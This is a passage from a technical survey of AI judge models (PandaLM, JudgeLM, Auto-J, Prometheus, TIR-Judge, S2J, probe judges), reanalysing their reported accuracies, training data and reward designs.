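Wang and colleagues call PandaLM-7B's performance "comparable" to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 judged 72 more pairs correctly than PandaLM-7B. That gap is about three standard errors if the pairs are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. PandaLM-70B judged only four more pairs correctly than GPT-4, so the two are effectively tied.

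According to the README, PandaLM-7B has 88.28% of GPT-4's ability, which is the ratio of their F1 scores. This ratio makes a weak judge look better than it is, because even a useless judge scores above zero. A judge that always answered "2" would be right on 472 pairs, 71% as many as GPT-4. PandaLM-7B was right on 120 more pairs than this baseline and GPT-4 on 192 more, so by this measure PandaLM-7B achieved a little over 60% of GPT-4's improvement.

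The published accuracy, recall and win counts make it possible to estimate what kinds of mistakes the judges made:

| Judge | Ties called | Right when it named a winner | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 318 | about 82% | about 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 330 | about 88% | about 0.50 |
| PandaLM-7B | 297 | about 75% | about 0.38 |

(The estimates assume that a judge recognises a win for response 1 as often as a win for response 2. They reproduce the published precision and F1 scores closely.)

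All three gave about three times as many ties as people did, partly because contradictory verdicts were counted as ties. Most of GPT-4's errors were ties on pairs where people had a preference. It picked a winner that people had not chosen in about 80 cases, compared with about 170 for PandaLM-7B. This second kind of error is usually worse for someone choosing between two answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest the annotators' kappa of 0.85 as a benchmark for judges, but they do not report the judges' kappas. Even GPT-4 was far below 0.85 by the estimates above.

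PandaLM-70B's F1 of 0.69 and GPT-4's of 0.62 appear to be different kinds of average, so they are not directly comparable. GPT-4's matches macro-F1, which counts the rare ties as much as the wins. PandaLM-70B's appears to weight each label by how common it is, because its recall equals its accuracy, as always happens under that weighting. Weighted the same way, GPT-4's F1 would be about 0.71, slightly higher than PandaLM-70B's.

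Fine-tuning made a large difference to LLaMA. Wang and colleagues tested untuned models by comparing the likelihoods they assigned to statements such as "Response 1 is better". LLaMA-7B was right on 12.1% of pairs, close to the 10.5% for always calling a tie. LLaMA-30B with five worked examples reached 42.2%, still below the score for always answering "2". An untuned LLaMA model run locally was therefore not an adequate replacement for PandaLM in 2023. Later open-weight models have made better starting points. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B agreed with the human labels on 73.17% of pairs.

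### Do the reasons and reference answers help?

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of PandaLM-7B on the verdicts alone, without reasons or reference answers. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.3%, and F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.32. They conclude that the additional text helps the model understand the task. Since PandaLM writes the verdict first, any benefit must come from what it learns in training.

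The verdict-only model's accuracy of 47.3% (47.25% to two decimals) is exactly that of a judge that always answers "2". Such a judge would have an F1 of 0.30 when labels are weighted by frequency, which is also close to the reported figure. The model may therefore have learned to give almost the same answer every time. This explanation works only if the researchers tested it with the responses in a single order, because swapping the order turns a constant "2" into a tie. If this explanation is correct, the experiment mainly shows that one training run failed.

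Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, trained new judges on PandaLM's data. A judge based on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, reached 72.4% accuracy on PandaLM's test set when it wrote its evaluation as text, and 70.9% when its output layer could only choose a label. DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller and also returned only a label, reached 72.3%, but its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the text-writing judge. These results suggest that a model can learn to pick winners from PandaLM's data about as well without writing explanations. The three accuracies can be compared with one another but not directly with PandaLM-7B's 59.3%, because accuracy on this test set also depends on the scoring rule.

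### Law, biology and newer models

Wang and colleagues also tested PandaLM on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and from two biomedical collections, PubMedQA and BioASQ. The answers came from models such as Vicuna and Alpaca. For lack of time, GPT-4 supplied the correct verdicts instead of people:

| Questions | PandaLM-7B | PandaLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 47.2% | 66.0% |
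| PubMedQA | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| BioASQ | 51.5% | 77.3% |

The figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which had matched people on only two-thirds of the general test pairs. If GPT-4 preferred a confident but wrong legal answer, PandaLM would be marked correct for agreeing and incorrect for choosing the right answer. Wang and colleagues also had people evaluate 30 BioASQ samples, but report only that PandaLM-7B and GPT-4 both tended to favour Vicuna.

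The tests may also have been very small. The paper describes sources with about 1,000 questions each, but a test of exactly 1,000 pairs could not produce the accuracies it reports to four decimal places. Those accuracies fit 53 pairs for the LSAT, 13 for PubMedQA and 66 for BioASQ, or multiples of these numbers. If PubMedQA had 13 pairs, the two judges' scores would correspond to 8 and 10 correct verdicts. The larger judge did better on all three sets, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

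A further test did use human labels. It compared instruction-tuned versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 at three sizes, with 100 pairs for each size. PandaLM agreed with people on 71, 68 and 66 pairs, a higher rate than its 59.3% on the main test. But people usually preferred Llama 2, so always choosing it would have matched their choice on 70, 68 and 56 pairs. PandaLM clearly beat that rule only for the largest models.

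### Choosing training settings

Wang and colleagues then used PandaLM-7B as intended, to compare training settings. For each of the five base models, they tried four learning rates, two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into updates), two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training, and checkpoints from each of five epochs. This gave 80 combinations per model.

To find the best of the 80 settings for each model, the PandaLM team split them into four blocks of 20, compared settings one after another to find a winner in each block, and then compared the four winners. This took 79 comparisons per model, whereas comparing every pair of settings would have taken 3,160. Running each comparison twice for all five models makes 790, close to the 800 reported. If each comparison used all 170 instructions in the validation set, PandaLM produced about 134,000 verdicts.

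A hosted judge could have been expensive at this scale. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) puts the price of evaluating one model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 questions, at about $24. At that rate, about three cents per question, 134,000 verdicts would cost about $4,000.

The search picked different settings for each model. Annotators then compared the resulting model with one trained on Alpaca's settings, using the same 170 instructions:

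| Base model | Optimiser | Learning rate | Schedule | Epochs | PandaLM's choice preferred | Alpaca's settings preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | AdamW | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | linear | 4 | 82 | 21 | 67 |
| Bloom-7B | SGD | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | cosine | 5 | 79 | 23 | 68 |
| Cerebras-GPT-6.7B | SGD | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | linear | not reported | 88 | 25 | 57 |
| OPT-7B | AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | linear | 5 | 68 | 26 | 76 |
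| Pythia-6.9B | SGD | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | cosine | 5 | 82 | 31 | 57 |

Alpaca's default settings were AdamW, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a cosine schedule and three epochs. On average, people preferred the model trained with the settings chosen using PandaLM 79.8 times and the model trained with the default settings 25.2 times. GPT-4 preferred the first model 47.0 times and the second 26.2 times, and it declared many more ties than people did.

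In all five cases, people preferred the model that PandaLM selected, by margins too large to be due to chance. This is better evidence of PandaLM's usefulness than its accuracy is, because it tests PandaLM on the task it was built for, selecting models.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from PandaLM's judgement. Alpaca's settings were the only alternative tested, and the four winning settings with a reported number of epochs all involved longer training. Training every model for five epochs might have worked as well, and so might choosing settings by GPT-4's verdicts, or at random among the longer runs. The 170 instructions also came from PandaLM's test set, and the search apparently used the same ones as the final comparison, which would give the chosen settings an advantage.

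For LLaMA, the paper also reports PandaLM-7B's ratings for the final comparison. It rated the selected model better on 33 instructions and the default better on 27, with ties on the other 110. A gap of six could easily be chance, so these ratings were weak evidence for PandaLM-7B's choice. The choice was still right, as people preferred the selected model by 82 to 21.

Other measures of quality did not always match people's preferences. LLaMA had a perplexity of 2.81 with the selected settings and 2.75 with the default ones, so choosing the lower perplexity would have picked the model that people liked less. On four standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, the selected settings raised the average score for LLaMA, Pythia and, very slightly, OPT, but lowered it for Bloom and Cerebras. People had preferred the selected settings for those two models as well, so the benchmarks could not replace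 comparing answers.

The choice of base model seems to have mattered more than the settings. When PandaLM ranked all ten models, LLaMA with Alpaca's settings came second, ahead of the other four base models with their selected settings.

### From single verdicts to a choice between models

PandaLM-7B could misjudge two in five pairs of responses and still choose well between models, because each choice rested on many verdicts. On the main test set, it favoured the same model as human annotators did in nine of the ten possible pairings of the five tuned models. The exception was Bloom against Pythia, where the annotators' verdicts were split 47 to 49.

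A short calculation shows when this works. Leave ties aside and let q be the share of instructions on which people prefer model A to model B. If a judge agrees with people with probability a, whichever model they prefer, it favours A on a share of

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(q − 0.5)

With q = 0.7 and a = 0.75, the judge picks A 60% of the time. Its margin is half the human margin, but the better model still wins, and the result becomes reliable with enough instructions.

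The calculation fails if the judge treats the models differently. Suppose people prefer A on 55% of instructions, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time when they prefer A but 85% of the time when they prefer B. It then favours A on only 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 42.5% of instructions. Testing on more instructions would only make the wrong result look more certain. A judge could show this bias if it favoured longer answers and B's answers were longer.

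Salinas and colleagues found that modest accuracy can be enough for ranking models. They used versions of the Qwen2.5 model as judges and compared their rankings of 26 models with a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. In a separate test, they measured how often the judges agreed with individual human choices:

| Size of the judge | Agreement with individual choices | Spearman correlation of model rankings |
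|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

The 3-billion-parameter judge ranked models nearly as well as one 24 times its size. Judges with fewer than 3 billion parameters were only slightly less accurate, but their rankings were far worse.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 48 judges to rank 63 systems, and the best ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's. Judges that did better on individual answers were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues point out that a judge can be accurate overall and still misplace one system if its errors consistently favour that system.

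More recent judges have the same problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, each with one Chatbot Arena user's vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the votes at a kappa of only 0.27, but its ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.17. The low kappas may partly reflect noise in the single votes.

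Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a judge needed to identify the system that people preferred. They used 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. Haiku reliably identified the preferred system in 22 of the pairs with 25 verdicts. Luna failed to do so in 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. In those 16 pairs, Luna's win rates were either close to even or favoured the system that people liked less.

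Choosing among 80 versions of one model is in one respect harder than ranking different systems, because many of the versions are nearly equally good. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that the usual tests of judges differ substantially from model development for this reason, and they test judges on systems closer in ability. The PandaLM experiment compared only the final winner with Alpaca's settings, so it did not show whether PandaLM could tell the best of the 80 settings from the tenth best.

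## Other ways to train a judge, from graded examples to reinforcement learning

PandaLM learned to reproduce GPT-3.5's verdicts on pairs of answers. Three judges from October 2023 also learned from a teacher model, but from different kinds of examples. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used numerical grades from GPT-4. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Auto-J, which writes a critique of one answer or of two. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a judge that grades by a rubric the user supplies. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) combined grading answers and choosing between two of them in one model.

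Two judges from 2025 were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts: TIR-Judge, from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025). RISE-Judge, also from 2025, falls between training on graded examples and reinforcement learning. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small layer that takes the model's internal state as input.

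| Judge | Training data | Input besides question and answers | Output | Source of labels | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 100,000 pairs | Sometimes a reference | Two grades, then reasons | GPT-4 | Matching the teacher's text |
| Auto-J | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers | Nothing | Critique, then choice or grade | GPT-4, with pairs checked against human choices | Matching the teacher's text |
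| Prometheus | 100,000 answers | Rubric and reference | Feedback, then grade | GPT-4 | Matching the teacher's text |
| Prometheus 2 | The same answers and 200,000 pairs | Rubric and, for most grading, a reference | Feedback, then grade or choice | GPT-4 | Matching the teacher's text |
| RISE-Judge | 40,000 pairs | Nothing | Analysis, then choice | Preference data and a stronger model | Matching example judgements, then preferring correct ones |
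| TIR-Judge | 26,000 pairs | Results of its own code | Reasoning and code, then grade or choice | People and checkable answers | Correct verdict, valid format and working code |
| S2J | 20,000 pairs | Nothing | Own solution, analysis, then choice | People and checkable answers | Correct verdict and good solution |
| Probe judge | 3,766 labels on 500 answers | One criterion | Probability that the answer meets it | GPT-4o | Matching the labels |

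### Where the labels come from

Zhu and colleagues took 105,000 questions and instructions from public collections and gathered answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored two answers to each question and explained the scores. It judged every pair twice, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. GPT-4's judgements cost about $4,000. The researchers used 100,000 of the questions for training and the rest for testing.

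One question states that the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums and asks how many they would have released if they had made two more. One answer is "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". JudgeLM gave the first answer a score of 10 and the second a score of 1. BARTScore gave the second a higher score than the first (−3.76 against −5.33), presumably because the reference answer begins with the same four words.

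JudgeLM's best-known result is its agreement rate of just over 90% with GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, a different test. A judge that closely matches GPT-4 can also share all of GPT-4's disagreements with people.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label Auto-J's training data, but they filtered the labels using human preferences. They collected pairs of answers that people had already compared and sorted them into 58 scenarios, such as planning or writing an email. They wrote 332 criteria for these scenarios and put the relevant ones in GPT-4's prompt. When GPT-4's verdict contradicted the human one, they discarded the example. They stopped at 100 examples per scenario, so Auto-J trained on about a thirtieth as many pairs as JudgeLM. The filter removes errors by GPT-4, but it probably also removes many close cases, as PandaLM's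 order-swap filter did.

The 960 single answers had no human grades to check against. For these, GPT-4 wrote one critique using the criteria and another without them, then merged the two and gave a grade. Li and colleagues did this because critiques written only with the criteria had been too narrow.

Prometheus was trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote to fit grades chosen in advance. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each describing a quality and what every grade from 1 to 5 means. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, it then wrote five answers, one intended to deserve each grade, along with feedback justifying the grade. This produced 20,000 answers at each grade, so Prometheus could not do well in training by favouring one grade.

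Each label in this collection therefore records the grade GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer, which may differ from the grade it would give the finished answer. When GPT-4 graded such answers, its grades had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.86. It had learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a deliberately mediocre answer, which is not quite the same skill as recognising mediocre answers by other authors.

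### Training on both orders

PandaLM's developers dropped pairs on which the teacher changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. JudgeLM and Auto-J instead trained on each pair in both orders, with the labels swapped to match, so that an answer's position gave no clue to the verdict. In a small experiment with a 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM and 3,500 examples, this raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%, but agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

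JudgeLM's final recipe combined the swaps with reference answers for a random part of the examples. Zhu and colleagues present these techniques as improvements, and in the small experiments they were. But the paper also contains results for judges trained on all 100,000 examples with and without the techniques. On tests without references, the percentages were:

| Size of JudgeLM | Agreement with GPT-4, plain | Agreement, full recipe | Same verdict in both orders, plain | Same verdict, full recipe |
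|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.7 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| 13 billion | 85.9 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| 33 billion | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.9 | 91.4 |

With plenty of data, the full recipe made verdicts more consistent but slightly less like GPT-4's. One possible reason is that part of its training used examples with references, while this test had none. The figure of just over 90% is for the plain version.

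Model size mattered more than any of these techniques. The 33-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of pairs after training on 3,500 examples, a higher rate than the 7-billion-parameter judge reached after 100,000.

### Does writing reasons make the verdict better?

JudgeLM writes its two grades first, so a user can stop it before it writes the reasons. On eight A100 graphics cards, the smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without reasons and 50 minutes with them. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that explains first. It agreed with GPT-4 about as often (75.5% against 75.9%) but had a much weaker preference for the first answer. Its contradictory verdicts favoured the first position over the second by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for the score-first version.

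Auto-J writes its critique before its verdict, but training on critiques did not make its choices match people's more often. Li and colleagues trained a second model on the same pairs with the critiques removed, and it matched human choices on 55.0% of test pairs, compared with 54.8% for Auto-J. Both figures are low partly because a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, and because people had called many pairs a tie. The result is further reason to doubt that judges generally need reasons, although PandaLM was less accurate without them.

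Prometheus did benefit from its feedback. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter version's correlation with the intended grades fell from 0.85 to 0.67 on new rubrics. On Vicuna Bench, 80 prompts with answers from four chatbots, its correlation with GPT-4's grades fell from 0.46 to 0.41. Applying an unfamiliar rubric may take more intermediate steps than picking the better of two answers. The benefit also depends on how the grade is derived from the evaluator's output. Wang, Zhang and Choi later found that Prometheus 2 judged better without reasoning when they averaged its possible grades, weighted by probability.

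A critique can still be useful to a reader who wants to know what to fix, if it is accurate. In one example that Li and colleagues present as a success, Auto-J criticises a grilled salmon recipe for giving no specific cooking times and not explaining how to tell when the fish is done. But the recipe gives 5 to 7 minutes on one side and 3 to 4 on the other, and mentions fish that "flakes easily with a fork".

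### Rubrics and reference answers in the prompt

A user who wants to know whether an email is formal enough for a manager needs a judge that applies that criterion. Prometheus therefore receives a rubric and a reference answer that would earn a 5. To find out which of these mattered, Kim and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge with one part missing. The Pearson correlations were:

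| Version | Rubrics from training | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Prometheus | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer reduced performance most in all three tests. Kim and colleagues explain that without one, a judge must work out a good answer itself before it can grade another. In the tests in the first two columns, GPT-4 had also written the reference and the top-graded answer in the same way, so similarity to the reference was an unusually good clue to the grade.

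The rubric seems unimportant in the first column, probably because the instructions there resemble the ones paired with the same rubrics in training. On Vicuna Bench, however, removing the rubric did almost as much harm as removing the reference. Anyone designing a judge's prompt should give more weight to the Vicuna Bench results, since real users bring new rubrics and answers that GPT-4 did not write to specification.

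The variety of rubrics mattered too. Kim and colleagues trained another 13-billion-parameter model on only 12 broad rubrics from FLASK, an existing evaluation set. On new rubrics its correlation was 0.45, no better than before training, while Prometheus reached 0.86. On FLASK itself its correlation was higher than that of Prometheus, 0.52 compared with 0.47, so narrow training was the better choice for a user who needed only those 12 rubrics.

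Auto-J, by contrast, receives no criteria in its input. GPT-4 had them in its prompt when it wrote the training judgements, but Li and colleagues removed them because earlier versions of Auto-J often just paraphrased them. Auto-J had to infer from the example judgements what matters in a travel plan or a summary. This makes it convenient to use, but the user has no rubric to change.

JudgeLM's experiments show what happens when the prompt in use differs from the one in training. The figures are percentages of agreement with GPT-4 after training on 3,500 examples:

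| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| With references | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| Random mixture | 76.9 | 80.4 |

Comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because GPT-4 changed most of its judgements when it had a reference. The figures only partly support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a judge does badly whenever training and use do not match. The judge trained without references did 7 points worse when it received them and leaned heavily towards the first answer, but the judge always trained with references lost almost nothing without them. The random mixture worked slightly better than either and is the obvious choice.

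### Combining grading and choosing

Some users need a grade for each answer, and others only need to know which of two answers is better. Auto-J learned to do both from a single mixed set of examples. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues tested whether such mixing is the best way to teach a judge both tasks.

They first made a set of pairs from the Prometheus data. Five answers to an instruction give ten possible pairs, so 20,000 instructions give 200,000. The existing grades determine which answer is better, and GPT-4 only had to write a comparison. The researchers then trained one copy of the open model Mistral-7B to grade and another to choose, and merged the two. In the simplest form of merging, each weight of the final model is an average:

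merged weight = α × grading judge's weight + (1 − α) × choosing judge's weight

If a weight is 0.2 in the grading judge and 0.6 in the choosing judge, α = 0.5 gives 0.4 in the merged judge. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger than either original. The released judges use a variant of this average called DARE-Linear, which did best of the six the researchers tried.

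The results for Mistral-7B, averaged over three tests of each kind, were:

| Training | Grades: Pearson correlation with GPT-4 | Choices: accuracy against human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| Grading only | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Choosing only | – | 72.6% |
| Both in one training run | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Two grading judges, merged | 0.517 | 64.1% |
| Two choosing judges, merged | – | 72.2% |
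| A grading and a choosing judge, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |

Training a judge on both tasks at once made its grades worse than training it on grades alone, but merging the grading judge with the choosing judge made them better. Merging two judges of the same kind brought no improvement, so the gain must come from what the choosing judge had learned. Averaging alone, which could cancel out some of the models' errors, does not explain it. Kim and colleagues say they cannot explain why merging works. They suggest that the two tasks are similar enough to share weights but different enough to interfere with each other in a single run.

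For choices, the gain at this size was under one point, and the merged judge did worse on some tests. On HHH Alignment, a set of human judgements about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 74.7% and the jointly trained judge 80.1%. The paper lists two different results for the merged judge on one of the grading tests. Using the lower one would reduce its average to 0.610, still the highest. The benefit was clearer with the larger Mixtral-8x7B, where merging raised accuracy on choices from 75.4% to 79.2% and the correlation for grades from 0.625 to 0.670.

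### Rewarding correct verdicts

A judge trained to copy GPT-4's text learns GPT-4's mistakes along with its reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs only the correct verdict for each pair of answers. The judge reasons about the pair in its own words and gives a verdict, which a program compares with the correct one. Correct verdicts can come from people, or from tasks such as mathematics where a program can check which answer is right.

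The judge makes several attempts at each pair. TIR-Judge and S2J both use DAPO, a training method that compares the attempts with one another. With Rᵢ for the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

Suppose six of eight attempts give the right verdict and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards don't differ, and DAPO skips the pair.

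Rewarding only the verdict can give bad reasoning the same reward as good reasoning. With two answers to choose from, bad reasoning still leads to the right verdict about half the time.

### Solving the problem before judging it

Sun and colleagues looked for signs that judges were failing to use their own knowledge. They had several models answer questions and then judge pairs of other answers to the same questions. Each model misjudged between 15% and 35% of the questions it had answered correctly. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models judged about 95% of pairs correctly. Part of the gap between answering and judging may be luck, since a model that guesses the right option on a multiple-choice question counts as having solved it.

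Their remedy, S2J, has the judge write its own solution before it compares the two answers. A correct solution adds 0.5 to the judge's reward, and a correct verdict adds another 0.5. For creative writing and other tasks with no single correct answer, a separate reward model (a model that outputs a score for an answer) scores the judge's solution and both answers. The solution earns its 0.5 if its score is closer to the better answer's score than to the worse one's. If the better answer scores 8 and the worse one 4, for example, any solution that scores above 6 earns the 0.5. When the reward model ranks the two answers wrongly, S2J discards its scores and rewards only the verdict.

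Sun and colleagues write that this reward links judging to solving. The formula does not quite do so, because it simply adds the reward for solving to the reward for judging. A judge that solves half the problems and judges half the pairs correctly gets the same average reward whether or not these are the same half. Any link has to come from the order of the text, because the judge writes its solution before it starts comparing.

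S2J seems to have helped in practice. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs raised its average accuracy on four test sets from 66.9% to 72.7%. Sun and colleagues report that S2J reduced the gap between solving and judging by 16.2% relative to the untrained model, while the same training with a reward for the verdict alone reduced it by 6.9%. Accuracy rose most, from 56.7% to 65.5%, on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is verifiably right and the other wrong. It rose from 60.4% to 64.3% on a companion set of human preferences.

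### Running code to check an answer

Some mistakes are hard to find by reading. One test prompt requires a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with at least 40 Os. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted the Os line by line, got 23 for one letter and 20 for the other, treated 20 as the larger number, and chose the wrong letter. TIR-Judge correctly chose the first letter after writing a few lines of Python that counted 58 and 60 Os and found lower-case text in the second.

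Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge to alternate between reasoning and code, with at most three pieces of code per judgement. The program returns each result to the judge, which can then continue its reasoning. The reward is

R = correct verdict × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean output)

where both terms on the right are either 0 or 1. A correct verdict in the required format with working code earns 1. If the code fails or the format is wrong, a correct verdict earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing in any case. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, where code is rarely useful, the judge earns the full reward only if it does not run any. When TIR-Judge grades answers one at a time, a verdict counts as correct if the better answer gets the higher grade.

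TIR-Judge has two versions. The researchers first trained TIR-Judge-Distill to imitate about 10,000 successful judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied reinforcement learning. They trained TIR-Judge-Zero without a teacher model. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it made four attempts at each training example, and the researchers kept one correct attempt, preferably a short one with little code. They fine-tuned the original model on these attempts, ran reinforcement learning again and repeated the cycle.

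The accuracies for choosing between two answers on PPE Correctness were:

| Judge | Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters | Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without code | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Untrained, with code | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.3% | 75.7% |

Access to code helped little without training, and it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in grading single answers from 61.1% to 56.7%. TIR-Judge-Zero, the version without a teacher, did better on this test. On IFBench, however, which tests whether answers follow instructions, it scored 68.9%, while the larger TIR-Judge-Distill scored 74.3%.

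The gains were largest where a program can check the answer. On questions with explicit constraints, like the letter to a friend, the larger TIR-Judge-Zero rose from 58.4% to 80.8%. Its training data included many prompts of this kind, which must also have helped. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 57.3% to 58.5%. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with code switched off, which did worse on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly better on chat and safety.

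### Learning from pairs of judgements

RISE-Judge is a compromise between copying a teacher and earning rewards, intended to improve judging without sacrificing the model's general abilities. Its developers first fine-tuned a model on written judgements, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts of which one is preferable. For a judge, these are two judgements of the same case, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. With j⁺ for the right judgement and j⁻ for the wrong one, DPO minimises

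loss = −log σ(β log [p_tuned(j⁺ | x) / p_start(j⁺ | x)] − β log [p_tuned(j⁻ | x) / p_start(j⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These are the ratios of tuned to starting probabilities from the discussion of preference tuning, and Z(x) again cancels. Unlike TIR-Judge, DPO can work from a fixed collection of judgements and does not need new attempts at every step.

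Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter RISE-Judge trained on 40,000 pairs. It scored 88.2% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On PPE Correctness the gap was smaller, at 59.1% to 56.7%. The training evidently improved the model's judging of chatbot answers more than its detection of wrong solutions.

### Reading the score from the model's internal state

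All the judges described so far give their verdicts in words. A probe judge instead tries to read quality directly from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a text. These numbers may contain information about quality that is missing from the model's stated verdict.

Xie and colleagues gave a model a question, an answer and one criterion, for example that the answer names the correct chemical. They took the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt and computed

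p(criterion met) = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Only w and b are trained, about 2,000 numbers for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The labels came from GPT-4o.

The researchers compared this with a written "yes" or "no" and with the probability of "yes" relative to "no". One of their test sets has 1,500 science questions, each with its own list of 6 to 11 criteria. The macro-F1 scores for matching GPT-4o's labels were:

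| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe did better than the largest one without. The probe had an advantage because it had learned from labels on 1,000 of these questions, while the other two methods had no training. Fine-tuning the whole 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's labels raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708, still below the probe's. However, that fine-tuning used complete lists of criteria, and the test presented one criterion at a time. On a second test set with simpler, standardised criteria, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts reached a weighted accuracy of 0.902, against the probe's 0.875.

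A probe needs few labels. It scored 0.767 on the science set with 50 training questions and 0.805 with 100. Its score fell to 0.741 on answers written by other models, so it had partly learned features specific to the answers in its training data.

### A small probe judge as a source of rewards

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute when a judge supplies the rewards, because the judge must grade every attempt on every criterion. Xie and colleagues tested whether a probe judge could supply them instead. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer science questions, changing only the judge. The reward was an average of the criterion scores, weighted by importance. Suppose a probe judge gives an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of meeting three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The reward is (4.5 + 1.8 + 0.4)/10 = 0.67. A judge that writes "yes", "yes" and "no" gives the answer 0.8,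 and would give the same 0.8 to a much better answer that also failed the last criterion.

GPT-4o then graded the trained models:

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.506 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.594 |

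The 1.7-billion-parameter probe judge produced the best model. It needed 2.3 hours of judging, against 25 hours for the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. Total training time fell by less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because much of the judging ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before. GPT-4o's labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

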